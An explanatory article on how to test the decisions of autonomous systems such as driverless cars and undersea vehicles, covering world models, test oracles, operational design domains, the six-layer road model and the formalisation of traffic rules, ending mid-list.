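# Evaluating the decisions of autonomous systems against a model of their environment

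## What is judged when a machine's decision is tested

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out an assigned task without moment-to-moment human control. Examples include driverless cars, undersea survey vehicles, some weapons, and language-model agents that read files and web pages and choose what to do next on a computer. Engineers have long known how to test the physical performance of such machines, including their speed, sensor range and rate of part failures. Testing their decisions is a newer discipline, which has taken much of its vocabulary from military test offices and software engineering.

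A self-driving car that brakes hard on an apparently empty road may have made a mistake, or it may have avoided a child the observer did not see. To tell which, an evaluator needs a description of the circumstances and a standard for what a car should do in them, and either can be wrong.

### From sensor to action

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (a nonprofit that does research for the US government), divide a machine's decision into stages. In perception the system interprets sensor data, in reasoning it draws conclusions from that interpretation, and in selection it picks a course of action. They write "select" rather than "decide" because the machine has already made many decisions before the last stage, such as whether a sensor reading indicates an object, what kind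 of object it is, and how many there are. People hardly notice doing this work when they see a brown dog, but a robot has to turn voltages or photon counts into an entry such as "dog, about 12 metres away, bearing 117 degrees", and its designers have to program or train every step.

Military testers usually describe the same sequence with the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, a model of decision-making from Colonel John Boyd. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) illustrates it with an undersea vehicle. The vehicle observes when its sensors turn signals into digital information and filter out noise. It orients when software interprets that information using what is already in memory, for instance by recognising a target or merging several contacts into one. It decides when its algorithms plan and compare sequences of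 elementary moves and choose one, and then it acts. Only observing and acting involve the physical world, so testers can use a simulated sea to exercise orienting and deciding, which happen entirely inside the computer.

The two vocabularies overlap but divide the process at different points. Perception covers "observe" and part of "orient", reasoning covers the rest of "orient", and selection corresponds to "decide". "Act" has no corresponding stage because the decision has already been made. A vehicle did not decide badly if its rudder jammed after it chose correctly, or if its sensor was already broken.

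Sparrow and colleagues concede that the stages cannot always be clearly separated in people or in some kinds of artificial intelligence. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have no identifiable point where perception stops. The division is still useful as a list of places to look, but an evaluator should not assume that every system has three separate components.

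### Decisions about goals, situations and actions

The stages locate a decision inside the machine. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, also from the Institute for Defense Analyses, sort decisions by what they settle. Their starting point is a theory of problem solving that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1972. In this theory an agent works its way through a set of problem states, which are descriptions of the environment, by applying procedures, which are whatever leads from one state to another. (Waiting counts as a procedure, because the world changes in the meantime.) The agent needs a goal, a representation of the state it is in, and a way to pick the next procedure. If the machine supplies any of these for itself, it is making a decision of the corresponding kind:

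- Setting goals or constraints, which Porter and colleagues call executive autonomy. These are "should" decisions, such as "I should turn left at the next street" or "I should avoid hitting pedestrians".
- Defining the current situation, or perceptual autonomy. These are "is" decisions: whether an object is a mine, whether a person is looking this way.
- Choosing the next action, or procedural autonomy. These are "how" or "what next" decisions, like those of an autopilot that keeps adjusting the controls to hold an airspeed.

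The labels apply to tasks, not to whole machines. A mine-clearing robot might choose its own path and identify mines by itself, but need a person to decide whether to disarm them. Oddly, the definition also makes an ordinary landmine autonomous, because it determines by itself whether whatever stepped on it is a target. Porter and colleagues accept this result because they want to establish which systems need which tests, not which systems should be called "autonomous".

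This sorting matters because the evaluator needs a different standard for each kind of decision. An autopilot is given its goal, so the evaluator checks whether it holds the altitude. A classification is checked against the facts. A goal that the machine set for itself is harder to judge, because the evaluator has to work out what the people who gave the order wanted and whether the goal serves it. In 2020, Porter and colleagues wrote that most machine learning involved no executive autonomy. Language-model agents now routinely split requests into sub-goals, so software testers have to judge such goals every day.

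Porter and colleagues considered Boyd's loop but preferred Newell and Simon's theory. They argue that the loop shows the importance of time very well, but is less helpful for scoping a task coarsely or finely, or for showing how far the agent has progressed through it.

### The world, the world model and the environmental model

An evaluator has to distinguish the world, meaning whatever is actually there, from descriptions of it. Ground truth is one such description. It is the world's state during a test, as the testers measure it independently of the system.

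The system's *world model* is the information it holds about its surroundings and itself. Sparrow and colleagues define it as the database that perception, reasoning and selection draw on. It need not resemble the picture a person would form. It is never complete, and how much it needs to include depends on the mission. In an example from Porter and colleagues, an airline pilot tracks altitude, airspeed and angle of attack but ignores the rotation of the earth.

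The *environmental model* is the testers' description of the conditions, actors and physical rules under which they judge the system. *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) defines a test as θ = (S, E, T, O), where S is the subject, E its environment, T a task for it to do, and O an oracle that checks its behaviour. Strictly, E is everything in the universe that is not part of S. Nobody can write all of that down, so testers model only a fraction of it. For ordinary software, that fraction may be an operating system and some hardware settings, but for a drone or a car it has to include a piece of the physical world.

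An invented example shows how the three can differ. A driverless car on a public-road trial is in the right-hand lane of a road with two lanes in its direction. Its map shows both lanes open, but this morning a road crew closed the right-hand lane just beyond a bend.

In the first run, the car stays in its lane at full speed. That is the right choice given its world model, which shows an open lane ahead and a slow van in the other lane. But cones actually block the car's lane, so the choice is wrong and the safety driver has to brake before reaching them.

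In the second run, the left-hand lane is empty, but a false radar return has put a vehicle there in the car's world model. A fault in the selection software makes the car move left anyway. Given the actual conditions, this is the right move, and nothing bad happens. Given the world model, it is a terrible decision, because the car steers into a space marked as occupied. A tester who looks only at outcomes will pass this run, and the same fault will cause a crash when the other vehicle is real.

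In the third run, the car's cameras detect the cones early and it merges left in good time, into a lane that its world model correctly shows as clear. But suppose the testers based their environmental model on the same old map. They will then expect the car to stay in lane, so they will mark the third run as an unnecessary lane change and, if they judge by lane choice alone, the first run as correct.

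| What the evaluator compares | Question the comparison answers | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision with world model | Did the system choose well, given the information it held? | Yes in the first and third runs, no in the second |
| World model with ground truth | Did the system have its surroundings right? | Only in the third run |
| Decision with ground truth | Was the action right in the actual situation? | Yes in the second and third runs, no in the first |
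| Environmental model with ground truth | Do the testers have a sound basis for their verdict? | No in all three |

If the testers had used a simulator built from the old map, it would have contained no cones for the cameras to detect, and the testers could not have found the discrepancy.

Some researchers have applied mathematical proof to the first row of the table. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) work with systems in which a separate program, a "rational agent", makes the high-level choices from an explicit list of beliefs, goals and plans. A conventional safety proof would try to show □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens (□ stands for "at all future moments"). Dennis and colleagues try to show □**B**¬bad, which means that at every moment the agent believes nothing bad is happening (**B**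 stands for what the agent believes). They work out which perceptions could reach the agent, and a program called a model checker then explores every combination of them. Because the proof covers any information the agent might receive, it doesn't need a detailed model of the real world.

Let "bad" mean that the car is in a stretch of lane that is closed or occupied. If the safety driver had not intervened, the first run would satisfy the formula about beliefs and violate the one about the world. The second run does the reverse. Dennis and colleagues hold that the belief version is the crucial one for complex decision-making, because it shows that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. It also bears on whether a human operator with the same sensor information would make the same decisions. They acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the system's decisions,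 not their effects outside it.

That drawback appears in a more recent continuation of the approach, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which gives as a sample property that the agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". A robot could satisfy this property while standing in the wrong room. The method also requires beliefs that a checker can read, which an agent program lists but a trained neural network does not. Sparrow and colleagues expect that it will often be difficult even to translate a machine's world model into terms that testers can compare with ground truth.

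### Test oracles

Any evaluation needs a way to decide whether the behaviour it observes is correct. Software engineers call this a test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviours from its incorrect ones. More formally, it is a function that takes a sequence of stimuli and observed responses and returns true or false, though it need not cover every case. For a program that squares its input, the oracle only has to check that the output equals the input times itself.

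Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with an ideal one that always gives the right answer, which nobody can have except in trivial cases. They call this ideal oracle the "ground truth", a phrase that vehicle testers use in a different sense. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The oracle used by the testers with the old map was unsound because it accepted the first run, and incomplete because it rejected the third.

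This idea is harder to apply to autonomous systems, even when the map is up to date. Birchler and colleagues define the oracle as a comparison that returns 1 if the actual behaviour equals the expected behaviour and 0 if it does not. This suits a function that adds two numbers, but a car may merge 150 metres before the cones or 120, and both may be fine. The comparison then works only if "behaviour" is defined abstractly enough to treat the two as the same. In practice, the expected decision is often a set of acceptable actions. Where nobody can specify even the set, testers use partial oracles, which catch some wrong behaviour, such as a collision, even though the right answer is unknown.

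### Why anti-lock brakes are easy

Some machines that decide for themselves do not pose these problems. Anti-lock brakes decide many times in one emergency stop whether to release and reapply the brakes. Sparrow and colleagues use them as their example of a system that needs no new test methods, because the decision depends on fairly simple thresholds on an easily understood sensor. *NHTSA Light Vehicle ABS Performance Test Development* (Snyder, Jones and colleagues, 2005), a study for the US road-safety agency, describes the mechanism. Sensors measure each wheel's speed and how quickly it changes. From these measurements, the control unit estimates the car's speed, detects when a wheel is about to lock, and adjusts the brake pressure.

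The oracle for a braking test, meaning the rule that decides whether the car passes, is simple. UN Regulation 13-H, as published on EUR-Lex, prescribes tests on surfaces with high and low grip to check that the wheels do not lock and the vehicle stays stable. In one test, the car brakes with its left and right wheels on different surfaces. The driver may correct the steering by up to 120 degrees in the first two seconds and 240 degrees overall, which anyone with the right instruments can measure.

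Even here, describing the environment caused problems. The regulation also calls for a measure of how much of the available grip the system uses. This is the braking rate with the anti-lock system working, divided by the coefficient of adhesion between tyre and road. Testers estimate that coefficient by braking one axle at a time with the anti-lock system switched off. Snyder and colleagues found that this method underestimates the grip, partly because peak friction keeps rising as the car slows down while testers hold the pedal force constant. Some cars had therefore scored above 100 per cent, which would mean they used more grip than the road offered. Snyder and colleagues recommended dropping the measure and judging the cars by stopping distance. They found the tests for locking and stability suitable as minimum requirements, with two amendments.

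The systems that Sparrow and colleagues put at the other end of the scale take in many kinds of input at once, maintain a complex world model and generate their own courses of action instead of choosing from a fixed list. They can face far too many situations to test one by one. The standard is also harder to write. The Department of Defense points out that a behaviour that is desirable in one set of circumstances is often undesirable in another, so the requirements have to state the circumstances in which each action is correct. This is manageable for "release the brake", but much harder when the system may generate an action that the people who wrote the requirements never considered.

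How much testing a system needs also depends on how well engineers understand it. Porter and colleagues compare a simple pressure-triggered landmine with one that fuses data from sensors across several parts of the spectrum. Both decide whether a target is valid, and a tester would measure the same thing in both. But engineers know exactly what sets off the pressure mine, so they can infer how it will behave in conditions they never tried. They can't do this with the sophisticated mine, so they have to test it in many more conditions.

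In driving software, some stages are much harder to judge than others. *MoDitector* (2025) describes a method for finding which module of a driving system caused a dangerous situation. To check the method's results, the researchers reran each case in a simulator and replaced the suspect module's output with a perfect one. For perception, they used the true positions of objects from the simulator. For prediction, they used the paths that other road users had actually followed. For planning and control, there were too many possible answers and no record of the right one, so they used immediate braking as the safest choice. Braking is a sensible substitute when a collision is seconds away, but it would fail as a general standard of good driving, since stopping dead in the open lane beside those cones, with a van close behind, would be a bad decision.

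## Describing the environment in which the system will be judged

The testers in the lane-closure example marked good driving as a mistake because their model of the environment came from an old map. Visiting the road would have corrected the model. But nobody can describe a road completely, so evaluators have to choose what to include and how finely to describe it. They make most of these choices before they know which details matter.

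### From the concept of operations to a list of conditions

Evaluators usually start from the concept of operations, the account of how, where and for what purpose people will use the system. The Department of Defense warns that these accounts traditionally leave many assumptions unstated, because human readers can infer them correctly. For example, a trained crew surveying a harbour doesn't need to be told that moored boats swing with the tide, but designers and testers can't assume that an undersea vehicle will infer this, so somebody has to write it down.

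The department records such assumptions through operational modelling. The team defines use cases, draws the main tasks as storyboards, breaks each task into specific behaviours, and writes out the procedures that link the system with other vehicles and people. Operators and end users then check the storyboards and the assumptions behind them. For instance, a drawing of a boat crew lifting the vehicle out of the water is more likely than the words "recover vehicle" to make people ask how high the waves can be, whether the propeller is still turning, and how the crew tells the vehicle to stop.

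The method takes time at the start and depends on experts. The department concedes that their input may be missing, incomplete or wrong. It also notes that stakeholders often assume, without noticing, that the machine will do the job as people do it now. If crews have always surveyed the harbour by day, the storyboards may show only daytime traffic, even though the vehicle could work all night.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, a method from the University of York, divide this early work into four activities:

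1. Define what the system will do without a person. A robot that delivers packages around an office may rely on someone to load them. Loading is then no longer one of the robot's tasks, but its environment now includes a person leaning over it.
2. Build and check an operational domain model, which sets out when, where and in what conditions the system will work.
3. Describe and check the operating scenarios. A scene is a snapshot, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes, such as a robot and an office worker approaching the same corner of a corridor from opposite directions.
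4. Write an argument, backed by evidence, that this description is good enough.

The argument's top claim is that the operating context "completely and correctly" defines the scope of safe operation. To support it, engineers have to show that they found every element that could affect safety, described each one in enough detail, and identified all the relevant scenarios. Yet Hawkins and colleagues say that nobody can specify every scenario for a place like an urban street. For such places the claim can't be literally true, and engineers can at best show that few relevant scenarios are missing.

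### The operational design domain

For road vehicles, engineers usually call the domain model an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) gives a taxonomy and a format for ODDs. The taxonomy has three main headings. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, including traffic lights and movable bridges. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

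A statement in an ODD can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in certain circumstances. Its boundaries have to be objective, so "light rain" would not be acceptable. An ODD for the car in the lane-closure example might include urban roads with a limit of 50 km/h, exclude snow, and allow up to 10 millimetres of rain an hour on lit roads but only 4 on unlit ones.

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions a machine is designed to operate in. ISO uses a separate term, the target operational domain, for the place where somebody wants to use it. An evaluator who confuses the two may copy the manufacturer's ODD into the environmental model and test a car only in conditions that suit it, leaving out the snow that falls every winter in the town it will serve. ISO is not quite consistent about how the two relate. It states that the target domain will often be larger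 than the ODD, and shortly afterwards that one can expect the ODD to contain the whole target domain. ISO probably means that a town should demand an ODD that covers its whole target domain but will often get a smaller one. If the ODD is smaller, ISO says the vehicle should carry out a fallback manoeuvre when it leaves the ODD.

The level of detail in an operational design domain (ODD) depends on who writes it. A city council might include one in the specification for a driverless transport service, while a manufacturer might write one to explain its system's limits. Either way, an ODD describes where a system may operate but not what it has to do there, as Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) point out in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*.

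### Six layers for one road

Vehicle testers can use the six-layer model to describe a particular road. The model comes from PEGASUS, a German research project on highway driving. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) extended it to city streets in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*. They compare it to a board game in which layers 1 to 3 make up the board, layer 4 contains the pieces, and layers 5 and 6 hang above the board and influence everything on it.

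The table below fills in the model for the road with the closed lane, using invented values. The right-hand column lists sources a tester could use to find out how often each condition occurs.

| Layer | Entry for this road, with ranges | Where to look for frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Two lanes in the car's direction, each 3.3 m wide; a bend of 120 m radius; asphalt with potholes up to 5 cm deep; limit of 50 km/h | Not needed, since these are permanent |
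| 2. Roadside structures | Hedge inside the bend, 1.5 to 2 m high; guardrail; street lamps | Site visits in summer and winter |
| 3. Temporary modifications | Right-hand lane closed, starting 30 to 80 m after the bend; 10 to 40 cones; warning sign up to 200 m before them, or none | Road authority's permits, repair crews' records |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Up to 15 vehicles a minute in the open lane, at 20 to 65 km/h; cyclists; up to 6 road workers on foot; an excavator | Traffic counts, roadside video |
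| 5. Environmental conditions | Up to 10 mm of rain an hour; wet or dry surface; wind up to 60 km/h; daylight or street lighting | Nearest weather station |
| 6. Digital information | Map up to 90 days old, showing both lanes open; roadworks message missing or up to 24 hours late; patchy mobile coverage | Map supplier's update log, coverage measurements |

Nothing in layers 1 to 3 changes during a test, so anything that changes belongs in layer 4 or above. A tree beside the road is in layer 2. While it falls it is in layer 4, and once it lies across the road it is in layer 3. The cones are a temporary modification, but a cone that is blowing away is a dynamic object. The excavator is also a dynamic object, even if it never moves, because it could. An object can have properties in two layers. For example, a traffic light's position is in layer 1 and its colour is in layer 6.

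Dividing the environment into layers lets testers reuse layers 1 and 2 for every test on the same road and examine one layer at a time when something fails. Scholtes and colleagues note that testers can test a motion planner without modeling roadside structures or weather. Tests of perception must include both, since a hedge or fog can hide things from the sensors.

Layer 6 lets testers record a false message alongside the true state of the road. Scholtes and colleagues consider this particularly important when the two differ. An earlier version of the model lists digital map data in layer 6. If the testers with the old map had entered it there, as information the car receives, they would have had to look elsewhere to find out which lanes were open.

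The main difficulty is agreeing on which layer each entity belongs in. Scholtes and colleagues found that earlier publications had moved entities between layers and renamed them, and they could not settle how long something may last and still count as "temporary". One earlier version set the limit at a day, but a German handbook has a category for temporary road markings that stay for more than 180 days, so Scholtes and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. The layers still vary between publications. Scholtes and colleagues put traffic signs in layer 1, whereas Shinde and colleagues, writing six years later, put road furniture and traffic rules in layer 2. A tester who asks another team for its layer 2 data could therefore get hedges or speed limits, depending on which version that team uses.

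It helps to describe the environment with a stricter vocabulary, such as an ontology, which is a formal list of entities, their properties and the relations between them. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) builds an ontology on the six layers. The Department of Defense also recommends ontologies for checking that requirements are consistent.

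### What to assume about other road users

The six-layer model contains no goals, norms or expected behaviour, because Scholtes and colleagues want it to describe only what an observer could see. But a tester judging whether the car left enough room behind a van needs to assume something about how hard the van might brake.

Standard 2846 from the IEEE, an international engineering association, deals with such assumptions. In its overview of the standard, IEEE (2022) observes that human drivers plan for what is reasonably foreseeable, not for everything that is physically possible. For example, they don't expect pedestrians on the pavement to leap into the road. The standard defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

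The standard describes a set of common driving situations, including following another vehicle, passing a cyclist and approaching a junction where something blocks the view. For each situation it lists the movements of other road users on which a safety model has to place limits. (A safety model is anything that represents the safety-relevant side of driving, such as a motion planner or a program that checks planned paths.) For a vehicle ahead, the condition is

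β(t) ≤ β_max

where β(t) is the vehicle's braking rate at time t. For a vehicle behind, there are three conditions:

α(t) ≤ α_max,  β(t) ≥ β_min,  ρ ≤ ρ_max

where α is acceleration and ρ is response time. The inequalities point in different directions because different behaviour causes the crash. A vehicle ahead is dangerous if it brakes hard, so its braking needs an upper limit. A vehicle behind is dangerous if it speeds up, reacts late and then brakes weakly, so its braking needs a lower limit.

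The overview gives these limits as symbols, without numbers, and the choice of number matters a great deal. IEEE cites two precedents from regulation. A UN rule for automated lane keeping treats any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German regulation allows the assumption that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Suppose that a car follows a van at the same speed v of 50 km/h, takes half a second to respond, and should be able to stop behind it without emergency braking. It then needs a gap of

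vρ + v²/(2 × 5) − v²/(2β_max)

The car's minimum safe following distance is the distance it covers before it responds, plus its braking distance, minus the van's braking distance. If the van brakes at no more than 5 m/s², the minimum is about 7 metres. If the van may brake at 10 m/s², it is nearly 17 metres. Two testers who choose these different values will therefore disagree about whether a car 12 metres behind the van is too close.

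Measurements can inform the choice but do not settle it. The IEEE working group reviewed 30 documents on how people and vehicles move. In one, pedestrians on a crossing without signals averaged 1.5 m/s, and in another, a jaywalker reached 4.6 m/s. The highest running speed in the review was 12.4 m/s, about as fast as the best sprinters in the world. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 3 metres from the path of a car doing 50 km/h, the car has 28 metres in which to react if the pedestrian moves at 1.5 m/s, and 9 metres at 4.6 m/s. At 12.4 m/s it has just over 3, so a car that had to allow for this could never pass a parked van at close to normal speed. IEEE wants to avoid limits that constrain the vehicle unnecessarily.

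IEEE does not claim that the standard's list of situations is exhaustive, and the standard's methods for checking a safety model set no pass or fail criteria for a given scenario. The literature review also found gaps, including little data on some regions and kinds of vulnerable road user. A status report from IEEE (2024) described a draft amendment with more scenarios and types of road user, and IEEE now lists the amendment as approved in 2025. A companion document from IEEE (2024) recommends ways to choose values for a given scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds, and check the choice against the safety model's output.

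### Frequencies and omissions

A range gives the possible conditions but not their frequency. Frequencies are fairly easy to find for single conditions but harder for combinations. Suppose that crews close a lane on a road for 12 full days a year and that it rains heavily in 5 per cent of all hours. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 0.16 per cent of hours, or 14 hours a year. They probably are not independent. Crews postpone resurfacing when the forecast is bad, which lowers the figure, but storms damage roads and lead to emergency closures, which raises it. A tester who has hourly records of both should count the hours in which they coincide instead of multiplying.

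The description should also record what it leaves out. ISO accepts that no practical ODD definition will cover everything in the target domain, and the Department of Defense asks teams to document the operational constraints they have assumed. Stating exclusions helps testers decide which runs count. If the ODD excludes snow, a tester who sees snow can classify the run as outside the domain. But if nobody thought about low sun, the tester can't tell whether a run into the sunset counts. It also helps to record why the team excluded something and what would make it reconsider. For example, a team might exclude horse riders because none appeared in four weeks of video, but reconsider if the stables reopen.

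### How a poor description shows itself

If a description is too narrow, the system will meet things the description omits. The Department of Defense gives the example of engineers who require a robot arm not to touch "the objects listed in reference X". No list can include every object that might enter the workspace, so the arm could knock over a mug of coffee without breaking the rule. On the road, one sign of a narrow description is that safety drivers take over in situations missing from the test plan. Another is a failed run that looked fine to everyone who watched it, as with the car that merged early to avoid the cones. Hawkins and colleagues are most concerned about scenarios that lie inside the stated domain but that nobody identified, because nobody will have assessed their risks or planned for them.

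A description can also be too coarse, so that one entry covers situations in which the system should behave differently. Hawkins and colleagues want separate entries for children and adults in the model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, because "people" hides differences that affect safety. A tester may first notice the problem when results vary for no apparent reason. For example, the shuttle might pass nineteen tests with "a person" nearby and fail the twentieth, even though the recorded conditions are the same in all of them.

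Adding detail multiplies the number of combinations to analyse. Ten parameters with five bands each give almost 10 million combinations, and every further yes-or-no distinction doubles the total. Hawkins and colleagues warn that too much detail makes analysis intractable. They offer no formula for the right amount and expect engineers to revisit the level of detail as they learn which scenarios matter.

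Some descriptions seem detailed enough to a person but leave out what the sensors respond to. Hawkins and colleagues mention an office model that lists "walls" and "doors". Lidar, which measures distance with reflected laser light, may not detect a translucent wall, so the model has to include the material. According to the Department of Defense, an undersea sensor's ability to detect a signal depends partly on how much the signal weakens along its path and on background noise, and a vehicle's own acoustic communications may interfere with its sonar. A description of the harbour giving only depth, waves and shipping would omit much of what determines whether the vehicle detects anything.

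The limits of the domain can have the same fault. If an ODD requires visibility of at least 100 metres but the car cannot measure visibility, it cannot tell when to start its fallback manoeuvre. If the testers don't measure visibility either, they cannot tell which runs were inside the domain.

### Checking the description against field data

Hawkins and colleagues recommend that experienced people from a range of backgrounds review the scenarios, if possible with simulations so that everyone pictures the same thing. They also suggest comparing the scenarios with operational data. For the road in the example, a team could record a few hundred trips, sort what it finds by layer, list everything that has no entry, and compare the measured ranges and frequencies with the assumed ones. A van doing 80 km/h in the open lane would show that the range in layer 4 is too small.

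The system's own logs are not enough to describe its environment. If the lidar can't detect a glass door, the door will be missing from both the log and the description, so comparing the two won't reveal the omission. Somebody has to walk the route or install a different kind of sensor. Field data also come only from the trips that people chose to make, so a fleet that stays in the depot when it snows will collect no evidence about snow.

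A condition that is missing from a long record may still occur regularly in service. If it occurs on a fraction p of trips, and the trips are independent, the chance of missing it on all of n trips is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. After 300 trips without a horse, the team can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that horses appear on fewer than about 1 trip in 100, but a service that makes 50 trips a day could still meet one about every other day.

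When the check finds a missing condition, the team has to review its earlier results, because the expected decisions were based on the old description. Once the testers in the example add the closed lane to layer 3, they have to mark the three runs again. If they judge by lane choice alone, all three verdicts reverse.

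## Deriving what the system should decide

Once the environmental model includes the closed lane, the testers know what the car will meet after the bend, but they still have to decide what it should do there. Presumably it should merge left unless a van is alongside, but it is unclear whether it may cross a solid line or how long it may wait behind the cones for a gap. The testers should answer such questions before the test, because anyone who has already watched the run will be tempted to treat whatever the car did as the natural choice.

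### Which decisions belong to the machine

The Department of Defense advises teams to define which decisions are the system's responsibility. At the cones, responsibility could fall to the planning software, which picks a gap in the left lane, to a separate emergency brake that can overrule it, or to a remote operator, who might have to approve a detour if no gap opens. Suppose the car stops, asks for a detour and waits four minutes for an answer. The car behaved correctly if the detour is the operator's decision, in which case the delay is a staffing problem, but it failed if it was supposed to make that decision itself.

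The department wants equally clear boundaries inside the system, between the autonomy software, fault management and runtime assurance (components that monitor the system during operation and step in when it nears an unsafe state). Otherwise, when the emergency brake stops the car just short of the cones, a tester can't tell whether the planner failed or the design allowed it to rely on the brake.

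The department also recommends stating what the system should do, but not how, unless the method matters. For example, "Merge before the cones without making other drivers brake hard" lets the car choose the gap. "Merge 150 metres before the first cone" removes that choice and may be impossible to obey on this road, because the closure starts at most 80 metres after the bend and sometimes no sign warns of it.

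### From the domain to a list of competencies

Shinde and colleagues try to derive a list of what a car must be able to do from its operational design domain. They distinguish a manoeuvre, such as applying the brakes, from a behaviour, which has a goal, such as changing lanes to avoid an obstacle. A behavioural competency adds the conditions and the criteria for success, so it is the only one of the three that a car can pass or fail. An example is "change lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap".

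The system's competencies are derived from which of the six layers dominate in each of three domains. Highways have structured lanes and fast vehicles. City streets add junctions, pedestrians and negotiated right of way. Hubs, such as freight depots, have their own site rules, loading bays that open and close, and digital messages assigning trucks to bays. This produces 21 competencies: eight for highways, eight for cities and five for hubs.

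Each competency then gets the same five-part description. For a lane change on a highway, it looks roughly like this:

- Trigger: the route or an obstacle requires the car to move into the next lane.
- Entry and exit: the car may start when the gap is large enough and the signs and road layout permit it. It has finished when it is centred in the new lane.
- Detection: the car has to notice vehicles in the next lane, how fast they are approaching, and their turn signals.
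- Metrics: these include violations of the safe gap and excessive sideways acceleration.
- Sensitivity to conditions: the minimum gap grows in rain, fog or darkness.

Combining a competency with particular conditions gives a test. In the paper's worked example, a car on a wet three-lane highway at night finds an obstacle in the left lane and must move to the centre lane, where another vehicle is cutting in. The time to collision, or the time until the two vehicles would meet if neither changed course or speed, is 1.5 seconds. To pass, the car must keep the time to collision above a minimum, which Shinde and colleagues raise by an illustrative 20 per cent for the rain and darkness. It must also keep its sideways acceleration within a limit and be centred in the lane within three seconds of completing the change.

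They leave the minimum as a symbol. If it were normally 3 seconds, it would be 3.6 on this night, so the car should not merge yet. But the pass criteria cover only lane changes that take place, not what the car should do while it waits with an obstacle ahead. Braking is a separate competency in the list, and Shinde and colleagues acknowledge they found no published formal specification of how a system should switch from one behaviour to another.

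The list has another gap that matters for the car at the cones: lane changing and emergency braking appear only under highways. A tester using the eight urban competencies for a city street with a 50 km/h limit would have no standard for judging a merge before roadworks. Shinde and colleagues call the taxonomy illustrative and not comprehensive, so this is hardly an error, but it means that going through the layers does not guarantee a complete list. A tester can catch such omissions by also working in the other direction, checking which competency deals with each entry in the environmental model, and would then find that no urban competency deals with the cones in layer 3.

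Shinde and colleagues regard the taxonomy as validated because a path-planning system they developed uses it. The system's existence suggests that programmers can work with the taxonomy, but it doesn't show that the taxonomy contains the right things.

### The robot arm

A competency also has to state the circumstances in which an action is right or wrong. The Department of Defense's robot arm shows how this fails, even for a simple task. The engineers want the arm to grasp a tool while avoiding the objects in its workspace. According to the department, such work often ends in one of two ways.

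Sometimes the engineers specify the behaviour in so much detail that they leave the autonomy designer nothing to do. Because they are not autonomy specialists, they are also likely to write requirements that conflict. For example, "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool" each look reasonable, but the tool is an object, so the arm cannot meet both requirements.

Listing the objects that the arm must not touch, and leaving the tool off the list, removes the contradiction. But the rule then again allows the arm to touch other unlisted objects, such as the coffee mug.

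Elsewhere, the engineers recognise the difficulty and strike out the detailed requirements as "untestable" or "not specific enough", keeping only a general one such as "the arm shall retrieve tools safely". Nobody can object to this requirement, but designers can't work out from it what to build, and testers can't work out what to measure.

A better requirement might limit the force with which the arm, or anything it is holding, can touch anything other than the tool. This covers the mug without naming it, and also covers a held wrench hitting the mug. But when the arm lifts the wrench off the bench, the wrench presses on the bench, so the bench needs an exception. A force that is harmless against a hanging cable may also injure somebody's eye.

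### One traffic rule in logic

For road traffic, legislators have already written many of the rules. Engineers can translate these into formal logic so that a program can check every recorded drive against them.

Take the German rule on following distance. A driver must, as a rule, stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. A first translation, for any other vehicle *v*, might be

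□ (ahead(*v*) ∧ same_lane(*v*) → gap(*v*) ≥ *d*)

At every moment, if *v* is ahead of the car in the same lane, the gap to *v* is at least *d*. *d* can be the minimum following distance worked out earlier from IEEE's assumptions, which was at least about 7 metres at 50 km/h.

This formula fails as soon as a van pulls in 6 metres ahead. The car breaks the rule at that instant, even if it was driving perfectly. So the rule needs an exception:

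□ (ahead(*v*) ∧ same_lane(*v*) ∧ ¬recent_cut_in(*v*) → gap(*v*) ≥ *d*)

Here "recent" might mean within the last three seconds, which gives the car time to drop back. Maierhofer and colleagues included an exception of this kind when they formalised German motorway rules in 2020. But the formula doesn't limit the car during those three seconds, and it could accelerate towards the van, so a second formula is needed. The exception also should not apply when the car squeezes in behind the van by changing lanes itself, so the definition of a cut-in has to exclude that case.

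When traffic is stopped, the formula for *d* gives zero, so a car touching the van's bumper would comply. Somebody has to add a minimum distance of perhaps 2 metres.

The remaining words are harder to formalize. The phrase "as a rule" allows exceptions that the law does not list. The law also forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. A child in the road is surely a compelling reason, and a hedgehog probably is not. A court can decide about a dog when a case arises, but anyone writing a formula must decide beforehand.

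Translating a traffic law into logic requires decisions that the law left open, so a tester who reports that a car "obeys the following-distance rule" should attach the formula. Once the rules are written in logic, the verdict doesn't depend on the observer, and a computer can check the rules for contradictions.

### Contradictions and rulebooks

Such a search can be quite simple. Suppose the testers give the car four rules for the road with the cones:

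1. Do not enter a closed stretch of lane.
2. Do not move into a space that another vehicle occupies.
3. Do not cross a solid line.
4. Do not stop in a lane open to traffic.

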